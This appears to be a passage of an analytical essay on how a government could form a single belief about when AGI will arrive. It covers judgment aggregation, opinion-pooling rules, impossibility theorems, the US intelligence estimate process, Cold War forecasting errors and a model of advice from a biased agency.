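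No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete (it takes a side on every proposition), consistent (it never accepts both a proposition and its negation) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever its other judgments imply).

The three offices show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters. P and Q each have two supporters, and so does the claim that P and Q are not both true, which the military and the ministry accept. The government must therefore accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to hold that P and Q are both true while denying each one, which is also a contradiction. The same argument works for any larger odd number of offices. An even number is simpler to rule out, because the offices can split equally over whether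 both premises are true. Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, prove a related result for a larger class of voting rules, including some in which the votes on different propositions affect each other.

This theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments, not the probabilities in an AI timeline. But a government has to say yes or no to talks, and it may have to base that decision on yes-or-no answers from its offices.

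Offices that disagreed only about dates would not face the dilemma. List and Pettit report that majority voting stays consistent if an odd number of members can be ordered so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. Ordering the offices by forecast always achieves this if they differ only about the year, because those who think AGI will have arrived by any given year are together at the early end. The government then adopts the date of the office in the middle. The offices in the table also disagree about verification, and no order works for P, Q and the decision at once. A government can therefore have a coherent majority view of when AGI will arrive but not of what to do about it.

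Every solution gives something up. If the offices vote only on the premises, the government accepts P and Q and opens talks that two of its three offices oppose. Whoever writes the agenda could also decide the policy by choosing which propositions count as premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion. The ministry, for example, might start from its certainty that talks would be a mistake and infer that verification must be impossible.

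Voting only on the decision keeps the government out of talks, as two offices want, but leaves it without an agreed reason. To make its views consistent, the government would have to overrule a majority on either P or Q, and the vote doesn't determine which one. It could instead require more than a two-thirds majority on each question. With three offices that means unanimity, so the government in the table would have no position on AGI, verification or talks.

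Deferring to one office always gives a consistent answer, but the other two offices' views then count for nothing. The intelligence agencies would open talks, and the military or the ministry would not. List and Pettit think it more realistic to give someone authority to settle only the cases where the votes conflict, with a right of appeal.

In the United States that person would often be the president, which suggests a simpler account in which the country expects AGI by 2032 if the president does. This may be all a modeler needs for a crisis that lasts a few hours. But a president may have no view on the date, and Trump's public statements don't reveal one. A five-year limit that began in 2027 would also outlast his term, which ends in January 2029, so the relevant belief would become someone else's partway through.

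### Behaving as if AGI were near

Another approach is to infer a state's belief from what it does, whatever its officials think. Pettigrew gives the example of a university where nobody believes that women's work is worth less than men's, but where the pay and promotion systems make most sense if the university believes it. By the same reasoning, the United States expects AGI by 2032 if that belief best explains its budgets, procurement and treaty offers. Actions such as funding a weapons program have an advantage over statements as evidence, because a government can announce any date it likes without spending money.

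A government's actions depend on what it wants as well as on what it expects. Suppose a program to protect AI laboratories from spies costs $50 billion and is useful only if AGI arrives by 2032. A government that thinks the program would prevent $100 billion of harm in that case should fund it if it sees more than a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2032. A government that thinks it would prevent $1 trillion of harm should fund it at anything above 5 percent. An observer who sees a government fund the program but doesn't know its estimate of the harm can't tell whether it puts the chance of AGI by 2032 above 50 percent or only above 5 percent.

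Treaty offers are ambiguous too. A state might propose a five-year limit because it fears AGI is close, or because it expects AGI in fifteen years and thinks it would give up little by accepting the limit. A state's budget may also fit no single date if one department orders ships to last thirty years on the assumption that naval war will change slowly, while another rushes to prepare for AGI in 2030.

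### Wendt's case for states as persons

Most scholars of international relations talk as if states had beliefs but, when pressed, call this a useful fiction. In *The state as person in international theory*, Wendt (2004) argues that states really are persons, at least in the sense that they pursue goals. Theories that treat them this way explain a good deal of world politics, and Wendt thinks this success would be a miracle if state intentions did not exist.

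Wendt also doesn't think these intentions reduce to those of individuals. An official may carry out a policy without sharing its aim. A state's intentions can outlast every person who first held them, and no individual can wage a modern war alone. Wendt still holds that a state's intentions depend on its people's, so if the members of two states had identical intentions, the states would too. He also draws on research into how groups think, including a study of navigation on a US Navy ship, where crew members share the work of finding the ship's position. States divide up knowledge similarly, so leaders "do not know everything their states know". This counts against treating the president's belief as the country's.

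Wendt's argument supports speaking of a state's beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are consistent. He lists four properties of a rational actor: a unitary, lasting identity, beliefs about its surroundings, consistently ordered desires and the ability to choose rationally. A bargaining model needs all four. A reply to Wendt, *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005), questions whether the state is ever, in practice, the perfect corporate agent he describes, and adds that such a state would be suspect. List and Pettit's theorem gives a more specific reason for doubt. Even if the views of a state's offices fully determine the state's views, no procedure that treats offices and propositions evenly can guarantee a coherent result. There is also no way yet to check whether a predicted date for AGI is correct.

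### The belief a bargaining model needs

A bargaining model needs the estimate that the decision-makers use when they settle the terms. Of the accounts above, the procedural one comes closest to providing this. It allows for negotiators who work from a date they privately doubt. It also separates belief from public statements, so if the cabinet gives Beijing a date of 2040 but plans for 2028, the model uses 2028.

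The other accounts can still help a modeler find that estimate. A survey shows which dates a government might adopt through its procedures, and budgets give some evidence of which dates it has adopted. A forecast that advisers have jointly committed to can serve as the estimate if they use it in their planning as well as their press releases. The president's own forecast is the right estimate when the president decides alone.

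By this standard, nobody outside the government can say whether the United States expects AGI by 2032, because its public positions don't include a year that negotiators could be working from. The date could also vary with the subject, since shipbuilders might plan around one year and arms control negotiators around another. A model of talks on AI limits would need only the negotiators' year, but even that wouldn't be enough for the government in the table. A majority of its offices agree that AGI will arrive by 2030, but whether the government negotiates depends on whether they vote on the premises or on the decision.

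## Combining several forecasts into one

A modeler who doesn't know which year the negotiators are using could try to calculate one from the separate offices' forecasts. The government could also do this itself and adopt the result. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for combining forecasts, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviewed a literature that was already extensive.

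### Three rules and three dates

A hypothetical government has four offices that disagree about the annual arrival probability, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. The intelligence agencies put it at 30 percent, the military at 15 percent, the economic ministry at 5 percent and the legislature at 2 percent. Each office expects its figure to stay constant, so an office with a figure of *h* puts the chance that AGI will still not exist after *t* years at (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. Its median is the value of *t* at which that chance falls to 50 percent.

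Here are three ways to combine the forecasts. Each gives every office a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1.

- The linear pool takes the weighted average of the offices' probabilities for any event *A*: *P*(*A*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*P*<sub>1</sub>(*A*) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*P*<sub>n</sub>(*A*).
- The logarithmic pool multiplies the offices' probabilities for each arrival year *y*, after raising each to the power of its weight: *P*(*y*) = *c* × *P*<sub>1</sub>(*y*)<sup>*w*<sub>1</sub></sup> × … × *P*<sub>n</sub>(*y*)<sup>*w*<sub>n</sub></sup>. The constant *c* rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
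- Averaging medians ignores the probabilities and combines only the middle dates: *m* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*m*<sub>n</sub>.

With equal weights, they give these results:

| Forecast | AGI in the first year | AGI within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies | 30% | 83% | 1.9 years |
| Military | 15% | 56% | 4.3 years |
| Economic ministry | 5% | 23% | 13.5 years |
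| Legislature | 2% | 10% | 34 years |
| Logarithmic pool | 14% | 52% | 4.7 years |
| Linear pool | 13% | 43% | 6.8 years |
| Average of medians | none | none | 13.5 years |

Counting from the start of 2027, this government expects AGI in 2031, 2033 or 2040, depending on the rule. Only under the logarithmic pool is AGI more likely than not to arrive within a five-year limit that runs through 2031. Whoever picks the rule can therefore move the state's date by nine years without changing any official's forecast.

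The two pools give similar forecasts for the first year but not for distant ones. The linear pool gives a 27 percent chance that AGI will still not exist after twenty years, mostly because the legislature puts that chance at 67 percent. The logarithmic pool gives only 5 percent. It multiplies the probabilities, so one very low value greatly reduces the result, and the intelligence agencies put the chance below 0.1 percent.

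Averaging medians is the easiest rule to explain to a minister, but it is also the hardest to defend because the offices with the most distant dates dominate the result. If the legislature lowered its annual probability from 2 percent to 1 percent, its median would double to 69 years and the average would rise from 13.5 years to 22. The same change would move the linear pool's median by about six months and the logarithmic pool's by about one month. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), would combine estimates of a quantity only by pooling the probabilities first and then calculating the estimate from the pool. Somebody would still have to choose which estimate to report, since the linear pool's median wait is 6.8 years and its mean wait is 20.

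In practice most people use the linear pool, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). The combined curve in the 2026 survey of national security practitioners was a linear pool with equal weights.

### Five years without AGI

Suppose five years pass and AGI has not arrived. No office has changed its mind, so each gives the sixth year the same probability it gave the first. The logarithmic pool also stays at just under 14 percent.

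The linear pool can give two different answers. If the government updated its original combined forecast by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, it would now put the chance of AGI in the next year at 7.6 percent. If it instead took an equally weighted average of new forecasts from the four offices, it would get 13 percent again.

The figure falls to 7.6 percent because a linear pool is equivalent to the forecast of someone who thinks that one of the four offices is right but doesn't know which. After five years without AGI, that person would trust the intelligence agencies less, since they gave that outcome only a 17 percent chance, and would trust the legislature more, since it gave 90 percent. Elkin and Pettigrew give the exact rule, which they credit to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Each office's new weight is proportional to its old weight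 multiplied by the probability it gave to what happened. The intelligence agencies' weight falls from 25 percent to 7.3, the military's falls to 19.4, the economic ministry's rises to 33.8 and the legislature's rises to 39.5.

A government that sets the weights by rank would not make this adjustment and would still announce 13 percent. Elkin and Pettigrew think the weights should follow the evidence. If two equally expert racegoers disagree about whether a horse won yesterday, they argue, the one who turns out to be right should get more weight when they both predict today's race.

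Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if it gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. With fixed weights, a linear pool can guarantee this only if one office has all the weight. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, warn that rules without this property are open to manipulation by anyone who controls when information comes out. In the example, an official who wanted a high figure would ask the offices for new forecasts, and one who wanted a low figure would update the old combined forecast.

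The logarithmic pool is always externally Bayesian. Genest showed in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain regularity conditions, it is the only rule with this property. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986) later described every such rule in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*. But the logarithmic pool gives the intelligence agencies as much weight after their forecast has failed for five years as it did before. A leader who had seen this might reasonably prefer the linear pool with changing weights.

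### What each pool preserves

The table compares the two pools when the weights are fixed and no office has all the weight.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| If all offices agree on everything, the result agrees with them | Yes | Yes |
| If all offices agree on one event, the result agrees about that event | Yes | Not always |
| The result for an event depends only on the offices' probabilities for that event | Yes | No |
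| Updating before or after pooling gives the same result | No | Yes |
| If all offices think two events are unrelated, so does the result | Not always | Not always |

Dietrich and List report a theorem that explains much of the linear pool's appeal. When there are more than two possible outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that keeps the offices' shared forecast when they agree completely and makes the result for each event depend only on their probabilities for that event. The theorem also rules out giving each office more weight on its own subject. Suppose the government trusted only the intelligence agencies about whether AGI would arrive within five years, and only the legislature about whether it would not. It would put 83 percent on the first and 90 percent on the second, for a total of 173 percent.

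The logarithmic pool has a different weakness, since its answer depends on how somebody divides up the possibilities. If the four offices use it to pool their probabilities year by year, the chance of AGI within five years is 52 percent. If they use it to pool their answers to a single yes-or-no question about the next five years, the chance is 40 percent. The linear pool gives 43 percent both times. Pooling the answers to several yes-or-no questions separately can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100 percent. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a forum post, describes three experts who each give one of three outcomes a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent, with each expert favoring a different outcome. Pooling each outcome separately gives 32.5 percent for each, which adds up to less than 100 percent even though one of the three has to happen.

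The linear pool can make events look related even when every office thinks they are unrelated. Suppose the intelligence agencies see an 80 percent chance of early AGI and an 80 percent chance that inspectors can verify an agreement, while the economic ministry puts both chances at 20 percent. Both offices think the two events are unrelated. Averaging their forecasts gives each event a 50 percent chance and gives a 34 percent chance that both happen, but if the events were unrelated, the chance of both would be only 25 percent. In the combined forecast, early AGI is therefore evidence that verification will work. The logarithmic pool avoids this problem here, but Elkin and Pettigrew report that it can't always do so.

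Whether either pool is suitable also depends on whether the offices have seen the same evidence. If they have read the same reports and interpret them differently, some kind of average makes sense. If each has seen different evidence, an average can miss what the evidence implies when combined. Suppose everyone started with a 20 percent chance of AGI within five years, and two offices then saw separate, unrelated test results that each justified raising it to 50 percent. Both pools give 50 percent, but someone who saw both sets of results should arrive at 80 percent. For such cases Dietrich and List recommend multiplicative pooling, which multiplies the probabilities without averaging them and corrects for what everyone knew at the start.

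Private evidence can make a unanimous forecast wrong. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives an example in which two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn and put it back. Both know that the urn contains many black balls and very few white ones. An observer asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both answer odd. A person who had drawn black would have expected no white balls and answered even, so the observer can infer that both drew white and that the number is two, which is even. Any average of their two probabilities would still favor odd.

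### When one office answers "never"

If the legislature changed its forecast from 2 percent a year to "never", the linear pool would still produce a combined forecast. The chance of AGI in the first year would fall from 13 percent to 12.5 percent, the median wait would rise from 6.8 years to 7.9, and there would be a 25 percent chance that AGI never arrives. If a second office also forecast "never", the combined chance of AGI would approach 50 percent but never reach it, so the government would have no median date. Averaging the offices' medians is impossible if even one office has no median date.

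The logarithmic pool cannot combine these forecasts. The legislature gives every year a probability of zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. The other three offices are certain that AGI will arrive eventually, so they give "never" a probability of zero as well. Every possibility ends up at zero, and no rescaling can make the total 1. Dietrich and List therefore allow only forecasts that give every possibility some chance. If the other offices had given "never" even a small probability, the rule would produce a result, but it would be absurd, because the legislature alone would make the government certain that AGI would never arrive.

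An obvious repair is to replace the zero with a small number, but the logarithmic pool's answer then depends heavily on which number is used. For the yes-or-no question about the next five years, the combined answer is 27 percent if the legislature puts the chance at 1 percent, but under 4 percent if it puts the chance at one in a million. The linear pool gives 40 or 41 percent in either case. Few people can say whether they think a chance is one in a hundred thousand or one in a million, so a rule that depends on the difference is a poor one for a government with confident skeptics.

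None of this applies to officials who reject the term AGI, as some survey respondents did. The government should leave them out of the pool or ask them about a more concrete milestone.

### Opposing a pact for opposite reasons

Governments forecast AGI partly to decide what to do about it, and offices can disagree about what they want as well as about dates. For example, two offices might be assessing a pact with a rival, with both scoring no pact at 0. Office 1 sees a 90 percent chance that AGI will come early. It scores the pact at −1 if AGI is early, because it thinks its country would win a short race, and at +5 if AGI is late, because it would welcome a stable truce during a long wait. Office 2 sees a 10 percent chance of early AGI. It scores the pact at +5 if AGI is early, because it fears an accident in a short race, and at −1 if AGI is late, because it thinks a long pact would only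 slow the economy.

| | Chance of early AGI | Pact if early | Pact if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 90% | −1 | +5 | −0.4 |
| Office 2 | 10% | +5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Averages | 50% | +2 | +2 | +2 |

Both offices oppose the pact. But a government that averaged their beliefs and their values, and then calculated the expected score, would sign it.

This result holds whether or not one office's points are worth as much as the other's. Office 1 would support the pact if it put the chance of early AGI below 83 percent, and Office 2 would support it if it put the chance above 17 percent. If they agreed on any figure between 17 and 83 percent, both would support the pact. Both oppose it only because they disagree so strongly about the date.

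Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, where people agree on a choice for contradictory reasons. In his example, the people of a small traditional country all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernizing neighbor. Some hope it will sweep away the old way of life, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. At least one group will be disappointed. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason to build the bridge, because a preference carries weight only through the reasons for it, and these reasons conflict. Their agreement is not a reason to leave the bridge unbuilt either.

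Mongin's argument removes the objection that signing the pact would override a unanimous judgment, but it doesn't establish that the government should sign. The case for signing depends on whether the average of 90 and 10 percent is a sensible forecast. It may not be if Office 1 has seen test results that Office 2 has not.

### Why no rule can respect every agreement

The principle that a group should follow its members' unanimous preferences is called the Pareto principle, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that it conflicts with combining forecasts fairly. They considered procedures that meet three conditions:

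- The group's belief depends only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values.
- When all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group never chooses an option when every member prefers another.

The only procedures that satisfy all three take the group's belief from a single member. Averaging fails because somebody can design a choice like the pact, on which the members agree but averaging their beliefs and values gives the opposite answer. Even if the government adopted Office 1's forecast of 90 percent, the pact would still score +2 as long as the government averaged the offices' values. The government would oppose the pact only if it also took more than nine-tenths of its values from Office 1.

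Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result in statistician Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Under certain technical conditions, if the group must follow every strict preference that all its members share, one member is a dictator. A stronger version of this requirement also makes the group follow a member who prefers an option when everyone else is indifferent. No procedure satisfies that version, because the dictator may be indifferent when another member is not.

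Mongin notes in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the contradiction can arise only if the members disagree about both probabilities and values. If the offices agree about what a pact would be worth at each date and disagree only about the date, a linear pool never contradicts a choice they all make.

A government could also respect its offices' agreement by averaging their final scores. The pact would then score −0.4, and the government would reject it, as both offices want. But this method never produces a probability of early AGI for the government, because each office's forecast stays tied to its own values. Mongin shows that such a group still satisfies a looser theory of rational choice, in which the value of an outcome can depend on the circumstances, so a state could make consistent choices about AI without having an AI timeline. He also finds that impossibility results return,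 under stronger assumptions, when the theory is strict enough to identify the group's probabilities.

### Weakening the unanimity condition

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, respond by limiting which agreements a group has to respect. They describe two gentlemen who both want to fight a duel. Each scores winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure he will win. They can't both be right, so their agreement is no reason for anyone else to approve of the duel.

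The restricted condition requires the group to be indifferent between two options if every member is indifferent between them and all members agree on the probabilities of the events that affect the outcome. It doesn't apply to the pact, because the pact's value depends on a date that the offices dispute. It would apply to two inspection schemes whose results depended only on equipment that both offices expected to work 70 percent of the time.

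Gilboa and colleagues prove that a group satisfies this condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities, and its values are a linear combination of their values. So the impossibility theorems don't rule out the linear pool. Gilboa and colleagues welcome this partly because a ruling party could otherwise cite the theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities. But their basic result doesn't fix the weights, and without further conditions it allows one member to have all of the weight.

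Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, objects that such a group still updates irrationally, much as the four offices did after five years without AGI. He revises the duel so that one man may have a better weapon. When everyone learns that he doesn't, a group that updated its averages by Bayes' rule would switch to favoring the duel, with a score of +0.08. A group that instead averages the men's new beliefs gets −0.19 and still opposes the duel. Dietrich assumes that small changes in members' views never cause sudden jumps in the group's, and that the group respects its members' agreement whenever they share all their beliefs. He proves that, under these conditions, a group can avoid the problem only by combining values linearly and beliefs logarithmically.

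Dietrich makes that last requirement weaker than the restricted condition because people can agree on a probability for contradictory reasons, like the officials who all expected AGI by 2032 but disagreed about whether larger models would be enough. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that the restricted condition can bind a group to a choice that all its members would abandon if they pooled their private information.

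*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) also proposes a test, which counts an agreement only if some single belief could justify everyone's choice. The two offices' opposition to the pact fails this test, because Office 1 opposes the pact only if the chance of early AGI is above 83 percent, and Office 2 only if it is below 17 percent. But if two offices with Office 1's values put that chance at 85 and 95 percent, their shared opposition would pass, because a belief of 90 percent could justify both.

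Some theorists don't require a single forecast. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss representing a group's belief as a range, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) studies groups that hold a set of probabilities. The four offices' combined forecast would then be a range, with a 2 to 30 percent chance of AGI in the first year. A range from 10 to 90 percent poses no problem for deciding on the pact, because under the averaged values the pact is worth +2 at every point in the range. But if both offices had Office 1's values, the pact would be worth +4.4 at one end and −0.4 at the other, and the government could not say whether it wanted the pact.

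## How an official estimate is made and reaches the leader

In the United States, the intelligence agencies combine their forecasts by negotiating a text. Governments rarely use a formula. The agencies' most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the president and other senior officials their joint judgment on a question. It is an official estimate, meaning a forecast that an institution issues in its own name after a set procedure, whatever its members think privately. The agencies have not published one on when AGI will arrive, but they have forecast other dates, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

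### From request to briefing

The agencies' partly published 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear program began by describing how estimates are made. Senior officials, military commanders or Congress can request an estimate, and the National Intelligence Council, which manages the work, can start one itself. A national intelligence officer, one of the council's specialists, circulates terms of reference that set the questions, assign the drafting and fix a schedule.

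The terms of reference could determine much of the answer in an estimate about AGI. The officer would have to define AGI, which might move the estimated date by years, and choose how far ahead to look. If the question covered only the next five years, an analyst who expected AGI in the sixth year would give the same answer as one who thought it would never arrive.

One or more analysts write a draft. After the council has criticized it, representatives of the agencies go through it line by line. A range of dates is most likely to narrow at this stage, because every agency has to accept the same sentence. Suppose one agency expects AGI between 2028 and 2034 and another expects it between 2031 and 2040. They could write "between 2028 and 2040", which covers both views but doesn't help anyone plan a budget. Or they could write "the early 2030s", which sounds more precise than either agency's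 own forecast but only reflects the overlap between them, from 2031 to 2034.

The representatives also state how confident they are in each judgment. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and is separate from probability, so an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the agencies' analytic standards, ties words to probabilities. In its 2015 version, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies wrote that AGI was likely by 2032, one reader could take that as 55 percent and another as 80. A bill before the Senate would write the directive into law, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). *Senate Report 119-51* describes another measure, which would require every agency to survey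 its staff each year on whether analysis is objective.

An agency that can't accept the common wording may record a dissent. In 2007 the agencies judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon sometime between 2010 and 2015. They gave late 2009 as the earliest possible date but thought it very unlikely. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to manage it before 2013. A bargaining model would need a probability for each year, which the estimate didn't give.

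The heads of the agencies then review the text together, and officials brief the president. The process normally takes at least several months, long enough for AI companies to release new models that change some analysts' minds. The range of dates can narrow again at the end, because busy readers may read only the key judgments (the short summary at the front) and a briefer with five minutes might mention only one year. A briefer on the Iran estimate could have accurately quoted 2009, 2013 or 2015.

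### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American officials in the 1940s tried to forecast when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. In September 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant told the secretary of war that a country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up with the United States in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, because he didn't think Soviet industry could support the work. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks.

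The official estimates fell between these views. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) covers the forecasts of the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, and Burr (2009) describes related documents from the Air Force and other agencies.

| Date of forecast | Source | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 to 1953 |
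| June 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | January 1950 at the earliest |
| December 1947 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA director, to Truman | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Air Force intelligence, in an interagency estimate | Most probably mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | Office of Reports and Estimates | Most probably mid-1953 |

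The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, three weeks before the last of these forecasts.

The analysts first gave a range and warned that any such estimate was "at best educated guesswork". Less than two years later, the director's memorandum to Truman singled out mid-1953, although he conceded that the project's exact status was still impossible to determine (Atomic Archive, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*). Steury concludes that further analysis made the forecasts more precise but less accurate.

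The main mistake concerned uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little usable ore, and the analysts trusted export controls to keep them short of equipment. The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the United States had reached in December 1942, so they estimated that a Soviet bomb was at least two and a half years away.

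The analysts had evidence against this. By January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, was reporting that it shipped 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The entire United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure was used to extract uranium metal from ore, and only a nuclear program would need so much of it. The shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts saw that this implied two large reactors, but they reasoned that the known ore reserves couldn't supply them, and they continued to trust the geology. One CIA scientist of the time later blamed hubris. Steury suggests that analysts with scientific training may also have been uncomfortable with reports from spies. The office also gave the bomb little attention, devoting none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between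 1946 and 1949 to it.

The final forecast shows that one part of a government can know something another part does not. On September 3 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris from the test. On September 20 Bush and other experts wrote to the Air force chief of staff supporting the finding that the Soviets had exploded a bomb. The same day, the Office of Reports and Estimates issued its paper giving mid-1953 as the date for the first Soviet bomb. The two documents supported different answers to what the United States then believed about the Soviet bomb.

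In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months". The committee's chairman then read out the most probable date in the estimates, which was 1953. The test came almost four years before that date but only about ten months before the earliest date in the estimates, so Hillenkoetter could defend the agency by citing the earliest one. According to Steury, this failure was the most prominent of the specific reasons given for abolishing the Office of Reports and Estimates in late 1950. The CIA rebuilt its analysis under a new director, Walter Bedell Smith, and the modern system of estimates dates from this period, which the CIA's *Watching the Bear* describes.

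### The missile gap

A few years later the agencies made the opposite mistake. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have ten prototype intercontinental missiles ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In August 1958 they thought it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. By August 1960 they could not agree on a number, so NIE 11-8-60, their estimate of Soviet long-range attack forces, set out three possible programs, each with different backers.

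| Forecast of August 1960 | Missiles on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 450 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 270 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 125 | 200 |

Historians usually put the true number in mid-1961 at four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. An American U-2 plane was on its way to photograph the area when the Soviets shot it down in May 1960.

The order of the forecasts fits the services' interests. The Air Force operated America's bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. But the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, gave a figure almost forty times too high, and the Army and Navy's was more than twelve times too high. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was huge and cumbersome, and the Soviets built only a few launchers for it while they developed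 a better one. The CIA and the services had all expected them to deploy it in quantity. No weighted average of the three forecasts could have come close to the actual figure of four, because an average can't be lower than the lowest figure in it.

Better evidence brought the agencies closer together. After satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet missile force at 10 to 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented with a figure of about 50, which was still far too high, but a year earlier its estimate and the Army's had differed by 150 missiles. The higher estimates had already influenced the 1960 presidential campaign, which John F. Kennedy ran partly on the claim that the United States was falling behind in missiles. Within weeks of Kennedy taking office, his defense secretary told reporters that it was not falling behind.

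The agencies did get one important date right in these years. They expected a Soviet satellite to reach orbit by the end of 1957, and Sputnik went up that October (Ryan and Keeley 2017, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*). The Eisenhower administration knew of the Soviet launch plans, whereas analysts had to infer the progress of the bomb and missile programs from uranium surveys or from what they thought a sensible rival would build.

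### What a leader can learn from a biased agency

The Air Force may have believed its numbers, but economists have also studied the harder case, in which an adviser knows the truth and wants the leader to act on something else. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, provides the standard model, which assumes that the adviser can say anything without penalty and that the leader can't check it.

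Suppose AGI will arrive *t* years from now, and that any value of *t* from 0 to 20 is equally likely. An agency knows *t*, but the leader doesn't and has to plan for AGI arriving in *y* years. The leader's loss is (*y* − *t*)², so being off by four years is four times as bad as being off by two. The agency's loss is (*y* − (*t* − 2))², because it wants the leader to act as if AGI will come two years sooner than it will. The leader knows about this bias.

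The agency can't credibly report the exact year. If the leader believed its reports, an agency that knew the answer was year 10 would say year 8. A leader who expected this would add two years to every report, so the agency would say year 6, and the leader would soon learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can still be believable. Suppose the agency says only whether AGI will arrive before or after some year *a*. A leader who hears "before" plans for the middle of the earlier range, *a*/2, and one who hears "after" plans for the middle of the later range, (*a* + 20)/2. For the agency to be honest on both sides of the line, it must be indifferent between the two plans when AGI arrives exactly in year *a*. It would then like the leader to plan for *a* − 2, so that year has to lie halfway between the two plans:

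*a* − 2 = ½ × [*a*/2 + (*a* + 20)/2] = *a*/2 + 5

This gives *a* = 14. The leader plans for year 7 after hearing "before" and year 17 after hearing "after". If AGI is coming in year 13, the agency wants the leader to plan for year 11, which is closer to 7 than to 17, so it truthfully says "before". If AGI is coming in year 15, the agency wants the leader to plan for year 13, which is closer to 17, so it truthfully says "after".

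The leader can't learn more than this. With more than two ranges, the agency would have to be indifferent at every boundary between reporting the two adjacent ranges. By the same calculation, each range would have to be eight years shorter than the one before it. Two ranges of 14 and 6 years fill the 20 years exactly. Three ranges would need lengths of *L*, *L* − 8 and *L* − 16, which add up to 20 only if *L* is 14⅔, and the third range would then have a negative length.

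The early range is wide because the agency would like the leader to believe "soon" whatever its own estimate. A report of "late" goes against the agency's interest, so the leader can take it more literally. The agency can credibly give more detail when its bias is smaller. With a bias of one year, it can distinguish three ranges, but with a bias of five years or more, the leader learns nothing from its report.

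The mistrust leaves both sides worse off. The leader's average loss is 12.3, compared with 33.3 without any advice and zero with honest advice. If the agency could commit itself to honesty, its own average loss would fall from 16.3 to 4. The leader could also gain by letting the agency choose the planning year. The plan would then always be two years too early, but the leader's loss would be only 4. Presidents seem unlikely to hand over decisions about war on these grounds, but they might let a department with a small, known bias set its own research schedule.

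Agencies can show a leader the evidence behind their estimates. A test result that the leader's own staff can repeat is more credible than a claim they cannot check, and a recorded dissent shows that somebody with access to the same material disagrees. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in *A Model of Expertise* (2001) that a leader can learn more by consulting two experts with opposite biases than by consulting only one. President Eisenhower had a similar arrangement with the Air Force and the Navy. Consulting opposed experts works best when at least one of them knows the answer, but no agency knows when AGI will arrive, and few leaders know exactly how biased their advisers are.

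### A war caused by advice

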